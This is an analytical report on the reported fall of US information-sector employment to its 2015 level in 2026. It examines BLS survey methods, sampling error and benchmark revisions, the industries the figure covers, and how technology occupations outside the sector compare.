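# The fall in US information technology employment to its 2015 level

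## The September 2026 figure and how it is produced

The information sector is an industry group in official US statistics. It covers software and other publishing, film and sound recording, broadcasting, telecommunications, data processing and hosting, and web search, and has a little under 2 percent of US payroll jobs. Every month the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that produces the country's main employment figures, estimates how many jobs the sector has. Its first estimate for September 2026 was 2.74 million, 10,000 fewer than in August.

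In *US IT Jobs Fall To Lowest Level Since 2015*, an October 6 article in India's Free Press Journal, Kumar reported that the sector had lost 24,000 jobs in three months and 120,000 in a year, bringing employment to its lowest level since 2015. Kumar called the sector the information technology industry and said AI, post-pandemic restructuring and layoffs were reshaping it. "Information technology" is a loose label for this group, which includes film studios and television stations but leaves out programmers at banks and hospitals.

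The 2.74 million figure is an estimate from a sample. BLS has already made small changes to the monthly figures behind it, and a much larger correction is likely in February 2027.

### What the survey counts

The figure comes from the Current Employment Statistics (CES) survey, also called the establishment survey. Each month BLS collects payroll records from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with some 622,000 worksites, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026), the bureau's monthly release of the results. These employers account for about 26 percent of all nonfarm payroll jobs. The survey covers a smaller share of the information sector, 20 percent, or 579,000 of 2.86 million employees in March 2025, according to the bureau's *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark*.

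Employers report everyone who worked or received pay for any part of the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. This includes people on paid leave but not those on unpaid leave. Someone who lost a job on September 25 drops out of the count in October at the earliest, so the change reported for September covers mid-August to mid-September.

The survey counts jobs rather than people, so someone on two payrolls counts twice. It excludes self-employed people who have not incorporated a business, farm workers, and employees of private households. The 2.74 million therefore leaves out unincorporated freelance web developers, even those who work for software companies. It includes an accountant on a software publisher's payroll, because BLS uses the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) to assign each workplace to an industry by its main activity, regardless of what individual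 employees do.

A second monthly survey, the household survey, counts people rather than jobs, so each person is counted once, and it includes the self-employed. The Census Bureau conducts it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) with a sample of about 60,000 households. It provides the unemployment rate and monthly figures on employment by occupation. It is much less precise about changes in employment than the establishment survey. BLS regards a monthly change in the national total as statistically significant only if it reaches about 650,000, compared with about 122,000 in the establishment survey. The household survey also has no data for October 2025, because the federal government shutdown prevented collection.

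### From payroll reports to 2.74 million

BLS does not reach the sector's total by adding up what employers report. It takes the previous month's estimate and moves it by the change among employers that reported in both months. The handbook of the Bureau of Labor Statistics sets out the calculation, which the agency performs separately for each narrow industry:

*jobs this month = jobs last month × (weighted jobs this month ÷ weighted jobs last month) + birth–death forecast*

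The two weighted totals cover only the employers that answered in both months, and the weights make each employer represent similar ones outside the sample. If an industry had 500,000 jobs in August, and the weighted total for its matched employers fell from 400,000 to 398,000 in September, the ratio is 0.995 and the September estimate is 497,500 before the last term. BLS then adds up the industry estimates to get the sector total.

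The last term accounts for firms that open and close. BLS draws its sample from unemployment insurance tax records, which arrive late, and in practice it cannot start collecting data from a new firm until the firm is at least a year old. Firms that have closed seldom answer surveys. BLS handles most of the problem by leaving closures out of the matched sample, which in effect keeps the closed firms' jobs in the estimate in place of jobs at new firms. In most months, the jobs lost at closing firms and gained at new ones roughly offset each other. BLS forecasts the remaining difference with a statistical model fitted to about five years of tax records.

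BLS estimates each month's level from the previous month's, so an error in one month's ratio carries into every later level until BLS replaces the level with a fuller count. The most recent such count in the official series is for March 2025. The September 2026 figure is therefore that count plus eighteen estimated monthly changes, and the reported one-year fall is based entirely on estimated changes.

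BLS also adjusts the figures for seasonal patterns, because many payrolls rise and fall at the same point every year. In the bureau's example, employment in education drops by about 20 percent at the end of the spring term and recovers in the autumn. BLS estimates the regular pattern in each series and removes it, so that readers can compare September with August directly. It recalculates the seasonal factors every month and applies the new ones to the latest three months.

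### How the figure has moved since October

Those new factors are one reason published figures keep changing. The other is that BLS publishes its first estimate before all the sampled employers have replied, then revises it in each of the following two months as more reports come in.

For the information sector the monthly revisions have been small. In *Payroll employment rose 162,000 in August 2026* (2026), the bureau gave the sector's August loss as 23,000; by the release of November 6 it was 21,000. September's loss went from 10,000 to 11,000. The monthly changes in the bureau's *Employment and Earnings Summary Table B*, as they stood on November 6, were these:

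| Month | Change in information-sector jobs |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | −6,000 |
| November 2025 | −5,000 |
| December 2025 | −6,000 |
| January 2026 | −27,000 |
| February 2026 | −23,000 |
| March 2026 | +1,000 |
| April 2026 | −6,000 |
| May 2026 | −5,000 |
| June 2026 | −19,000 |
| July 2026 | +4,000 |
| August 2026 | −21,000 |
| September 2026 | −11,000 |
| October 2026 | −1,000 |

The rows sum to a loss of 28,000 jobs for the three months to September and 124,000 for the twelve, slightly more than the 24,000 and 120,000 in the October headlines. September was an ordinary month in a year when losses averaged a little over 10,000 a month. January, February, June and August together account for 90,000 of the 124,000 jobs lost.

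The decline slowed after September. The sector lost only 1,000 jobs in October, and *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the December 4 release, reports that BLS found little or no change in any major industry in November. It is too early to call this a turning point, because the sector also gained slightly in March and July, and further losses followed both times.

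### Whether 10,000 can be told from zero

A different sample of employers would have produced a somewhat different estimate for September. The standard error measures this chance variation, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 9,237 jobs for a one-month change in information-sector employment. The bureau generally uses a 90 percent confidence level, which gives a margin of about 1.6 standard errors, or roughly 15,000 jobs, in either direction.

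The first estimate of a 10,000 loss therefore has a range from a loss of about 25,000 to a gain of about 5,000. Because that range includes zero, the September figure alone does not establish, by the bureau's standard, that the sector lost any jobs that month. The revision to 11,000 does not change this. Of the thirteen months in the table, only January, February, June and August had changes larger than the margin, and all four were losses. Consistent with this, the bureau wrote that the information industry "lost jobs" in August, but in its October release it listed information among the industries with little change.

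The twelve-month fall is more certain than a single month's change, because real losses add up over a year while chance errors partly cancel. If each month's error were unrelated to the next, the standard error of a twelve-month change would be 9,237 times the square root of twelve, or about 32,000, and the 90 percent margin would be a little over 50,000. The fall of 124,000 is more than twice that margin. Ten of the twelve months to September also show a loss.

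This calculation is rough, and its weak point is the assumption that the errors are unrelated. Sampling is only one source of error. If the birth–death forecast misses jobs at new firms, it may well do so month after month, and those errors would not cancel because they are in the same direction.

### The benchmark revision

BLS checks for errors of that kind once a year, when it replaces its March estimate with a nearly complete count. The count comes mostly from the unemployment insurance tax reports that nearly all employers have to file with their state, which cover about 97 percent of the jobs within the survey's scope. BLS fills in the rest from other records. The gap between the count and the earlier estimate is called the benchmark revision, and BLS treats it as a rough measure of the survey's total error.

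The drawback of the tax-based count is its delay. On August 27, Berger (2026) pointed out in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* that the survey ran through July 2026 but the tax-based count only through December 2025. The next day BLS published the count for the first quarter of 2026, along with a preliminary estimate of the revision for March.

In *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), BLS found that the survey had missed 87,000 information-sector jobs in March 2026, or 3.0 percent. This upward revision was the largest of any sector in the release in percentage terms, while the national revision was downward, by 79,000 jobs, or 0.1 percent. BLS gave no cause specific to the sector. It said only that revisions tend to be proportionally larger in individual industries because sampling error is greater there. Sampling error seems an incomplete explanation,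 since 87,000 is well beyond the margin of about 50,000 that unrelated monthly errors would produce over a year.

This estimate was public five weeks before the September job figures, but the 2.74 million figure does not include it. BLS does not adjust its official series until the final revision, which it will publish in February 2027 with the January employment figures.

The effect on the September comparison can be estimated because BLS follows a fixed procedure. According to *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025), BLS assumes that the error built up at a steady rate since the previous March and spreads the correction accordingly. An 87,000 revision raises the April 2025 level by 7,250 jobs, the May level by 14,500, and so on up to the full amount in March 2026. The September 2025 level, six months into the period, would rise by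 about 43,500. After March 2026, BLS adds the survey's monthly changes to the revised March level, so the September 2026 level would rise by the full 87,000.

| | September 2025 | September 2026 | Fall over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official series, November 6 | about 2.86 million | 2.74 million | 124,000 |
| With the preliminary revision | about 2.91 million | about 2.83 million | about 80,000 |

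By this calculation, the sector still shrank over the year, but by about a third less than the official series shows. The difference comes entirely from the months from October 2025 to March 2026, and September's loss of 11,000 is unchanged. The change in the level of employment matters as much as the smaller fall, because any claim that employment is at its lowest since a given year depends on the level.

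The actual result in February will differ somewhat because BLS will also recalculate the seasonal factors and the birth–death forecasts, and may change the preliminary revision. For total nonfarm employment, the preliminary cut for March 2025 was 911,000 and the final one 861,000. The year before, a preliminary cut of 818,000 shrank to 598,000.

Revisions of this size are not unusual for the sector. Between 2014 and 2024, its final benchmark revisions ranged from a cut of 2.1 percent to an increase of 3.0 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Seven of the eleven were upward, and the average size, ignoring direction, was about 50,000 jobs. The largest was an increase of 84,000 in 2021, so the 87,000 revision would exceed them all if it stood. One year's revision also does not predict the next. The preliminary estimate a year earlier lowered the sector's job count by 67,000,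 according to Fox Business' *US job growth through March revised lower by 911K*.

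## Which industries the figure counts, and which of them lost jobs

Several of the six industries in the information sector have little to do with computers. Publishing, which includes software companies, was the largest of the six in October 2026, with 880,000 of the sector's 2.73 million jobs.

Press coverage often treats the whole information sector as "tech". One example is *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026), an article in Human Resources Director, a magazine for personnel managers. It describes the sector as covering software, data processing, web hosting, publishing and broadcasting, but leaves out film and telecommunications, the two industries that have lost the most jobs since the sector's peak in 2022.

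### How a workplace gets its industry

NAICS gives every establishment, meaning a single business location, a code of up to six digits. The first two digits identify the sector, and further digits narrow it down. For example, 51 is information, 513 is publishing and 5132 is software publishers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Reconstruction of CES time series* (2024), employers use a supplement to their unemployment insurance tax reports to describe what each location does. If one location houses two distinct activities with separate payroll records, BLS treats them as two establishments. Otherwise BLS counts everyone who works there under the main activity.

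A film editor on a studio's payroll therefore counts toward the 2.74 million, and a layoff at the studio lowers what the October headlines called information technology employment. An editor who does similar work at an advertising agency is counted in the advertising industry, which is outside the sector.

Employment statistics classify telephone-line technicians by their employer's industry. Those who work for a phone company count as telecommunications workers, while those who work for a contractor that builds lines count under construction, which has its own category for power and communication lines. If a phone company hands its line work to such a contractor, information-sector employment falls even if the same people keep doing the same work.

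A programmer at a bank usually counts as a banking employee, but industry codes apply to locations rather than companies. A bank's separate head office can fall under "management of companies and enterprises", and a data centre at its own address could receive a data-processing code, which would put its staff in the information sector.

Engineers at IT consultancies are the most awkward omission from the headline figure. NAICS classifies consultancies that design systems or write custom software for clients as computer systems design, which it groups with law firms and accountants in professional and business services. Computer systems design had 2.35 million jobs in October 2026, nearly as many as the whole information sector. An engineer who leaves a consultancy to write similar code at a software publisher moves into the information sector without changing occupation.

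Industry names within the sector can also be misleading. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides publishing into software and a second group that covers newspapers, periodicals, books and directories. NAICS puts the two together because both kinds of company create copyrighted works and bring them to market. Social networks and streaming services fall under "broadcasting and content providers", so a software engineer at a social network counts as a broadcasting employee. This grouping dates from the 2022 revision of NAICS, which put more weight on what a company provides and less on how it delivers it. The revision split the old category for internet publishing and web search among eight new codes.

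### Losses in the year to October 2026

The monthly jobs release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives seasonally adjusted employment for all six industries and for computer systems design. The figures below are in thousands of jobs.

| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change | Percent change | Share of sector's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 594.1 | 559.1 | −35.0 | −5.9% | 30% |
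| Computing infrastructure, data processing and hosting | 480.7 | 454.8 | −25.9 | −5.4% | 22% |
| Publishing, including software | 903.5 | 880.0 | −23.5 | −2.6% | 20% |
| Film and sound recording | 348.0 | 328.4 | −19.6 | −5.6% | 17% |
| Broadcasting and content | 342.8 | 327.6 | −15.2 | −4.4% | 13% |
| Web search, libraries and other information services | 183.7 | 184.3 | +0.6 | +0.3% | −1% |
| **Information sector** | 2,853 | 2,734 | −119 | −4.2% | 100% |
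| Computer systems design (outside the sector) | 2,379.7 | 2,354.1 | −25.6 | −1.1% | – |

(The shares add to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.)

Five of the six industries lost jobs. Telecommunications, where employment was falling long before chatbots existed, lost the most. Together with film and broadcasting, it accounts for 59 percent of the sector's loss. Data processing and hosting is the clearest example of a technology industry in decline. It lost more than 5 percent of its jobs within a year.

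Computer systems design lost about as many jobs as data processing and hosting did, but it is five times as large, so it shrank by a much smaller percentage. Combined with the information sector, it would form a group of 5.09 million jobs that shrank by 2.8 percent over the year, compared with 4.2 percent for the information sector alone.

The technology industries accounted for little of the widely reported September loss. In the revised estimate of 11,000 jobs lost, telecommunications lost 4,900, broadcasting 3,600, publishing 2,600, and data processing and hosting 900, while film and web search gained slightly. Technology's share was larger in August, for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated a loss of 23,000 jobs, including 8,000 in data processing and hosting, 7,000 in publishing and 5,000 in broadcasting. Changes of a few thousand in a single industry may be sampling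 noise, so the yearly figures are a better guide.

### Software publishers

Publishing is the hardest line in the table to interpret because it combines a large software industry with a shrinking print one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Publishing Industries* shows a steady decline from 893,400 jobs in June to 880,000 in October, which is more than half of the year's loss. The series does not separate software jobs from print jobs.

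A more detailed table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics does separate them, with two limitations. It covers only nonsupervisory employees, a group that includes programmers who do not manage anyone. It also has no seasonal adjustment, and it runs from November 2025, not October. It splits broadcasting as well (again in thousands):

| Nonsupervisory jobs | November 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
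|---|---|---|---|
| Software publishers | 498.8 | 500.5 | +1.7 |
| Newspaper, periodical, book and directory publishers | 189.7 | 180.8 | −8.9 |
| Radio and television stations | 92.5 | 85.7 | −6.8 |
| Streaming services, social networks and other media networks | 170.8 | 164.4 | −6.4 |

Nonsupervisory employment at software publishers was flat. All of the decline in publishing's nonsupervisory employment came from print, with an especially large loss of 9 percent at periodicals.

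Software publishers probably still cut some supervisors and managers. Total publishing employment fell by 23,500 over the year, while nonsupervisory employment in publishing as a whole fell by only 7,200 over these eleven months. November 2025 is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because the whole information sector lost only 5,000 jobs that month. Most of the remaining losses must therefore have been among supervisors and managers.

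The same pattern appears across the sector. Nonsupervisory employment fell by 73,000 between November and October, while total employment fell by about 114,000, so managers and supervisors lost roughly 40,000 jobs. They hold about a fifth of the sector's jobs but account for more than a third of the loss. The comparison is rough because it mixes adjusted and unadjusted figures, both from a sample, but the gap is large.

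### A narrower total for technology industries

These figures allow an estimate of how much of the sector's decline took place in technology industries, starting with total employment at software publishers, including managers. Software publishers had 72.4 percent of publishing's nonsupervisory jobs in November 2025 and 73.5 percent in October 2026. If managers make up about the same share of jobs in software as in print, these percentages also apply to total publishing employment. That gives about 655,000 software jobs in October 2025 and 646,000 a year later, a loss of around 8,000.

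The next step is to add the other industries that most people would call technology, inside and outside the sector:

| Thousands of jobs | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software publishers (estimate) | 654.6 | 646.5 | −8.1 |
| Computing infrastructure, data processing and hosting | 480.7 | 454.8 | −25.9 |
| Web search, libraries and other information services | 183.7 | 184.3 | +0.6 |
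| *Technology industries inside the sector* | 1,319.0 | 1,285.6 | −33.4 |
| Computer systems design | 2,379.7 | 2,354.1 | −25.6 |
| *All of these technology industries* | 3,698.7 | 3,639.7 | −59.0 |

On this definition, technology industries inside the information sector lost about 33,000 jobs, or 28 percent of the sector's total loss. Their employment fell by 2.5 percent, compared with 5.6 percent in the rest of the sector. If computer systems design is included, technology employment fell by 1.6 percent. So the industries that best fit the phrase "information technology" shrank, but by considerably less than the figure in the headlines.

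The estimate for software publishers is the least reliable number here, but an error in it would not change the result much. If software publishers lost no jobs, the technology share of the sector's loss would be 21 percent. If print publishers lost only the 8,900 nonsupervisory jobs in the detailed table and software publishers lost the rest, the share would be 34 percent.

Counting telecommunications, which lost 35,000 jobs, would make a bigger difference, raising the technology share from 28 to 58 percent. It could reasonably be included because phone and internet companies run digital networks and employ many engineers. But they also employ line crews and shop staff, and few readers of a headline about IT jobs would think of those workers.

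Social networks arguably belong in the technology total, but the published figures combine them with streaming services and cable channels, a group that lost 6,400 nonsupervisory jobs. Makers of computers, communications equipment and semiconductors are classed as manufacturing, so the total excludes them. They added 11,700 jobs over the year. Including these manufacturers would reduce the fall in technology employment from 1.6 to 1.1 percent.

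### Since the peak of November 2022

Many charts of the sector start in November 2022 because OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month. The sector was then at its peak of 3,115,000 jobs. In *ChatGPT and Tech Jobs*, a post on the economics news site EconReporter, Cloud Y (2026) objected that such charts show little about coders, because most of the lost jobs were in media. Cloud Y counted telecommunications, data processing and web search as information technology, and publishing, film and broadcasting as media. By August 2026 film had lost 126,300 jobs, telecommunications 96,500 and publishing 82,700. Cloud Y put the total losses at 133,800 in information technology and 291,700 in media.

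Those two totals cannot both be right, because they add up to 425,500 and the whole sector had lost only about 369,000 jobs. The media total appears to be wrong. It is 291,700, which is exactly the loss in film plus twice the loss in publishing, so Cloud Y seems to have counted publishing twice and left out broadcasting. Subtracting the other industries' losses from the sector's total leaves about 26,000 for broadcasting, so media lost about 235,000 jobs. That is still more than information technology lost, but about 1.8 times as many rather than 2.2.

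The losses in the post can also be added to the August 2026 employment levels to recover approximate levels for November 2022, with broadcasting again as the remainder. BLS has revised its August estimates slightly since the post appeared, so these levels could be off by a thousand or two. They make it possible to extend the comparison to October 2026 and to separate the latest year from the earlier decline (thousands of jobs):

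| Industry | November 2022 | Loss to October 2025 | Loss from October 2025 to October 2026 | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and sound recording | 451 | 103 | 20 | 27% |
| Telecommunications | 661 | 67 | 35 | 15% |
| Publishing, including software | 969 | 66 | 24 | 9% |
| Data processing, hosting, web search and other information services | 676 | 12 | 25 | 5% |
| Broadcasting and content | 357 | 15 | 15 | 8% |
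| **Information sector** | 3,115 | 262 | 119 | 12% |

The film industry had about a seventh of the sector's jobs at the peak but accounts for nearly a third of the jobs lost since.

A more serious objection to Cloud Y's argument is that it counts software publishers as media, although they employ the coders the charts are supposed to be about. By October 2026, the media industries as the post defined them had lost about 242,000 jobs and the technology industries 139,000. Moving software publishers to the technology side narrows that gap, and would reverse the ranking if they accounted for more than about 51,000 of the 89,000 jobs lost in publishing.

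Software publishers probably have not lost 51,000 jobs since November 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information* series for software publishers is a yearly index in which 2017 equals 100. It was 168.0 in 2022, 171.8 in 2023, 169.4 in 2024 and 171.7 in 2025. If software publishers had about 655,000 jobs in 2025, the index implies an average of about 641,000 in 2022. A loss of 51,000 since November 2022 would require nearly 700,000 jobs in that month, 9 percent above the year's average. That is unlikely, because the 2023 average was only 2 percent higher than the 2022 average.

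Software publishers' actual loss is uncertain. If they employed as many people in November 2022 as they did on average in 2023, they have lost only about 10,000 jobs. Estimating from print publishers' losses gives a higher number. In another *Employment for Information* series, employment at newspaper, periodical, book and directory publishers fell by about 5 percent a year between 2022 and 2024. If that pace continued, print lost a little over 50,000 jobs by October 2026, which leaves a loss of about 36,000 for software. Both estimates are below 51,000, so the media industries lost more jobs than the technology industries even with software counted as technology.

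Cloud Y's main conclusion therefore still holds after the correction, but it fits the first three years of the slump better than the latest year. Between November 2022 and October 2025, data processing, hosting, web search and the other information services lost about 12,000 jobs, or 4 percent of the sector's total loss. In the following year they lost 25,000, or 21 percent, all of them in data processing and hosting. Film's share of the loss fell from 39 percent to 17 percent.

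The benchmark revision in February 2027 could change these figures. The 87,000 jobs in the preliminary revision are more than three times the latest year's loss in data processing and hosting. If a large part of those jobs is in that industry, much of its recent decline could disappear.

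## Whether employment is really at its lowest since 2015

Information-sector employment has returned to its 2015 level, but it is not at its lowest since then. It was lower during the pandemic slump, and only then. In the spring of 2020 it fell well below its September 2026 level of 2,735,000 jobs, and it took until about the end of that year to recover to that level. The benchmark revision in February 2027 may make even this description inaccurate.

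### The months below 2.74 million

The article that carried the headline also contains a figure that contradicts it. Kumar wrote that employment grew during the pandemic from about 2.61 million "in March" to more than 3.12 million in late 2022. The article does not say which year that March was in, but 2.61 million is less than 2.74 million.

The sector's average employment for 2020 was below its September 2026 level, which confirms that the sector was smaller in at least some months of that year. Plunkett Research's *Employment in Selected Information & Entertainment Industries, U.S.* puts the average at 2,864,000 in 2019, 2,721,000 in 2020 and 2,856,000 in 2021. The lower months probably came after March, because the March count was taken before most businesses closed. If January to March matched the 2019 average, the other nine months averaged about 2.67 million.

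The low point seems to have been close to 2.6 million jobs. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Job Market Exhibits Modest Healing* reports that the sector lost another 38,000 jobs in May 2020, when restaurants and hotels were already rehiring, leaving it 9.6 percent below its level a year earlier. Taking 9.6 percent off the 2019 average gives about 2.59 million. The May figures were first estimates, but the result is close to Kumar's 2.61 million, which is probably from later in 2020 than March.

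The date of the recovery is less certain. The annual average rose by 218,000 between 2021 and 2022, or about 18,000 jobs a month. If the sector was already growing at that pace in early 2021, employment passed 2,735,000 around the end of 2020. It would then have been at or below its September 2026 level from April to about December 2020, though the end date could be off by a few months.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) includes the pandemic in its list of turning points, the *CES Peak-Trough Tables*, although one could argue for leaving it out as a freak event. A decline normally has to last at least six months to count, but BLS makes an exception for 2020 because the job losses were so large and affected nearly all industries. BLS cannot yet call September 2026 a trough, because it does not designate turning points in the latest five months of a series.

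After the December jobs release, the financial news site Wolf Street reported more carefully in *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) that employment had "dropped to 2015 levels". It put employment at 2.74 million in November, up 1,000 from October but down 7,000 over three months and 109,000 over twelve. Both declines imply a November level of about 2,739,000, so BLS must have raised its October figure by about 4,000.

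### How much of the record is due to the film industry

Nearly all of the pandemic slump was in film and sound recording, which includes cinemas. Subtracting that industry from the sector gives a rather different history. The figures for 2018 to 2022 are annual averages from Plunkett Research, and those for October 2026 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (thousands of jobs):

| | Information sector | Film and sound recording | Rest of the sector |
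|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,839 | 441 | 2,398 |
| 2019 | 2,864 | 438 | 2,426 |
| 2020 | 2,721 | 301 | 2,420 |
| 2021 | 2,856 | 379 | 2,477 |
| 2022 | 3,074 | 459 | 2,615 |
| October 2026 | 2,734 | 328 | 2,406 |

The film industry lost 137,000 jobs between 2019 and 2020, while the whole sector lost 143,000. Only about 53,000 of the lost film jobs were in film and video production, and most of the rest were probably lost because cinemas closed.

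Outside film, the sector barely shrank in 2020, grew strongly until 2022, and has since returned to about its 2018 size. Film has 113,000 fewer jobs than in 2018, slightly more than the whole sector's net loss of 105,000. Without the losses in film, the sector's employment could not be described as the lowest since 2015.

### The decline after 2001

The sector was much larger at the start of the century. Nevada Workforce's *US Economic Summary* (2026) gives the sector's highest monthly level as 3,716,000 jobs, before seasonal adjustment. The summary does not date the peak, but annual figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Full-time and part-time employees* (2025) suggest it came in or around 2001. They show the sector growing from 3,240,000 employees in 1998 to 3,631,000 in 2001, then shrinking every year to about 2.71 million in 2010.

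The technology stock crash began in March 2000. According to Wolf Street, employment started to fall about a year later and kept falling for about a decade. By 2015 it had recovered to only about 2.74 million, a quarter below the 2001 peak.

The two declines compare as follows:

| | After 2001 (annual averages) | After November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 3,631,000 | 3,115,000 |
| Fall after two years | 12% | 7% |
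| Fall after four years | 16% | 12% |
| Average monthly loss over four years | 11,900 | 7,800 |
| Fall after nine years | 25% | – |

The present decline is slower than the one after 2001 and so far about half as deep. The sector has taken four years to lose as much as it lost in two years then. The table probably understates the difference, because it measures the earlier decline from an annual average, which smooths out the 2001 peak, and the present one from the highest single month.

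The earlier decline also took longer to ease. The sector lost 272,000 employees in 2002 and another 180,000 in 2003, and it came close to stabilising only in 2006 and 2007, when it lost about 20,000 in total. It then lost 179,000 in 2009, during a deep national recession. If the present decline followed the same course, it would continue until about 2031, but two declines are too few to base a forecast on.

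Much of the long decline was in older industries. *Conversation Starter*, an analysis by the jobs website Glassdoor of data up to November 2023, found that "Traditional Information" industries had lost 46 percent of their jobs since their 2001 peak. "New Tech" industries grew rapidly in the 2010s and had overtaken them. New Tech employment rose by 10 percent in 2021 and 9 percent in 2022, then fell by 1 percent in 2023. The sector's similar totals in 2015 and 2026 therefore do not mean that it had the same mix of jobs in both years.

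### The decline since November 2022

The sector has not lost jobs at a steady rate since Cloud Y's peak of 3,115,000. The levels in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Information* (2026) series and Wolf Street's November figures divide the decline into four years. The last column applies the preliminary benchmark revision, spread over the months as BLS normally does it (thousands of jobs):

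| Twelve months to | Official series | With the preliminary revision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | −163 | −163 |
| November 2024 | −67 | −67 |
| November 2025 | −37 | +21 |
| November 2026 | −109 | −80 |
| **Total** | **−376** | **−289** |

The decline was steepest in its first year. About a third of that year's losses came from April to August 2023, when employment fell from 3,053,000 to 2,997,000, as then recorded in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Information* (2024) series. The decline slowed for the next two years, then sped up again in 2026. Unlike the drop in 2009, this second drop came while total US payroll employment was growing, by 885,000 jobs in the year to October 2026.

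Under the preliminary revision, the sector was growing again by 2025, so the losses of 2026 would be a new decline rather than an acceleration of the earlier one. The total fall since the peak would be 9 percent instead of 12 percent.

The revision also affects when the sector lost its pandemic job gains, which matters for the argument that companies were correcting earlier over-hiring. In the official series, employment had fallen back to its 2019 average of 2,864,000 by May 2025. With the preliminary revision, it did not drop below that level until June 2026.

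### A smaller share of all jobs

The number of jobs in the sector is about the same as in 2015, but the US economy has added more than 17 million payroll jobs since then. The sector's share has therefore fallen even without a fall in its level:

| | Information-sector jobs | All payroll jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 peak | 3.7 million | about 132 million | 2.8% |
| 2015 | about 2.74 million | about 142 million | 1.9% |
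| 2020 average | 2.72 million | about 142 million | 1.9% |
| October 2026 | 2.73 million | 159.3 million | 1.7% |

The sector's share of employment fell from 2001 to 2015 mostly because the sector lost jobs, and it has fallen since 2015 entirely because employment grew elsewhere. If the sector had kept its 2015 share, it would now have about 3.08 million jobs, nearly as many as at the 2022 peak. Measured by share, the pandemic hiring boom was less exceptional than it looks in a chart of the number of jobs, because it raised the share only slightly above its 2015 level.

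The number of information technology jobs reached a low point during the pandemic, but their share of total employment did not, because many other industries lost proportionally more jobs. In May 2020, retail employment was 12.2 percent lower than a year earlier, and leisure and hospitality employment was 40.5 percent lower, according to Haver Analytics.

The low share is also a more robust finding than the low level. Adding the 87,000 jobs in the preliminary revision would raise the share only from 1.72 to 1.77 percent, still well below where it was in 2015 and 2020. But the share can shrink without the sector being in trouble, because rapid hiring in health care lowers it even when information employment holds steady.

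### Why the record could disappear

The 2015 comparison depends a good deal on the previous benchmark revision. In December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Information* (2025) series listed November 2025 employment as 2,915,000. After the revision published in February 2026, the figure for that month was 2,848,000, or 67,000 lower. If the bureau had kept the older level and recorded the same monthly losses afterwards, the September 2026 figure would have been about 2.80 million.

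The next revision may more than reverse that cut. If it adds 87,000 jobs, the September level would be about 2,822,000, slightly below the 2018 average and far above the 2020 average. Employment would be at its lowest since about the spring of 2021. Leaving out the pandemic, it would be near its level of 2018 or shortly before, rather than that of 2015.

Estimates from the payroll processor ADP also suggest that the official level is somewhat low. HCAMag's *The information sector has been shrinking for 3 years* (2026) reports that ADP's count fell from 3,054,000 in January 2023 to 2,827,000 in April 2026. The April figure is roughly midway between the BLS count of 2,787,000 for that month and the level of about 2,874,000 that the preliminary revision would give. The article also says the sector "has never regained its pre-COVID employment level", but its own numbers contradict this. ADP's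 April count was 1.8 percent below that of February 2020, which implies about 2,879,000 jobs before the pandemic, and the 2023 peak was well above that.

Changes in industry definitions are another reason to treat an exact ranking with caution. Charts of payroll employment from the Council of Economic Advisers (2020) used the 2017 version of NAICS, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now uses the 2022 version. BLS reconstructs earlier figures to fit new definitions, but a figure copied from an old table may cover a slightly different group of workplaces.

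The choice of industries makes a much larger difference than these adjustments. Computer systems design, which is outside the information sector, had about 1.9 million jobs in 2015. The information sector and computer systems design together had about 4.65 million jobs then and have 5.09 million now, an increase of 9 percent. By that broader definition, "information technology" employment is well above its 2015 level, even after the past year's losses.

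## Technology workers in the rest of the economy

Most technology workers have jobs outside the information sector, so their number can hold steady or grow while the sector shrinks. Occupation statistics classify people by the work they do rather than by their employer's industry, so technology occupations include a network administrator at a hospital but not a receptionist at a software publisher.

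### How many there are and where they work

The most widely quoted monthly figures on technology occupations come from CompTIA, which began as a trade association for the computer industry and now sells training and certifications. CompTIA's *Job postings for future hiring a positive* reports that more than 6.6 million people worked in these occupations in January 2026, about 4 percent of all workers. It also reports that technology companies employed 5.25 million people, counting workers in any occupation.

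CompTIA's monthly releases do not show how many people belong to both groups. Its yearly estimate of "net tech employment", which counts people in either group once, allows a rough calculation. *Key employment metrics, market insights and the impact of AI revealed* (2026) forecast nearly 9.8 million for 2026 after growth of 185,499, which implies about 9.6 million in 2025. Subtracting the 5.25 million at technology companies leaves about 4.35 million people who do technology work elsewhere, or two-thirds of the 6.6 million in technology occupations. The share could be off by several points because the yearly estimate may cover more occupations than the monthly one.

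The share outside the information sector is higher still, because CompTIA defines technology companies broadly. For May 2026, CompTIA's *Tech Jobs Report* (2026) lists these industries:

| Industry | Jobs, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| IT services, custom software and systems design | 2,373,900 |
| Makers of computers, semiconductors and components | 993,300 |
| Telecommunications | 574,300 |
| Cloud infrastructure, data processing and hosting | 466,100 |
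| Web search and other information services | 180,600 |

They add up to 4.59 million, about 660,000 less than the January total of 5.25 million. The difference is close to the estimated number of jobs at software publishers, so CompTIA presumably includes those as well. In that case, only about 1.9 million of the 5.25 million jobs are in the information sector. If technology occupations are as common there as at other technology companies, the sector employs around 800,000 people in them, or one in eight technology workers.

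If those 800,000 jobs had declined by 4.2 percent in the year to October, as jobs in the whole sector did, the loss would have been about 34,000. That is 0.5 percent of all technology workers, and a small amount of hiring at banks, hospitals and factories could offset it.

### What CompTIA reported for August to November

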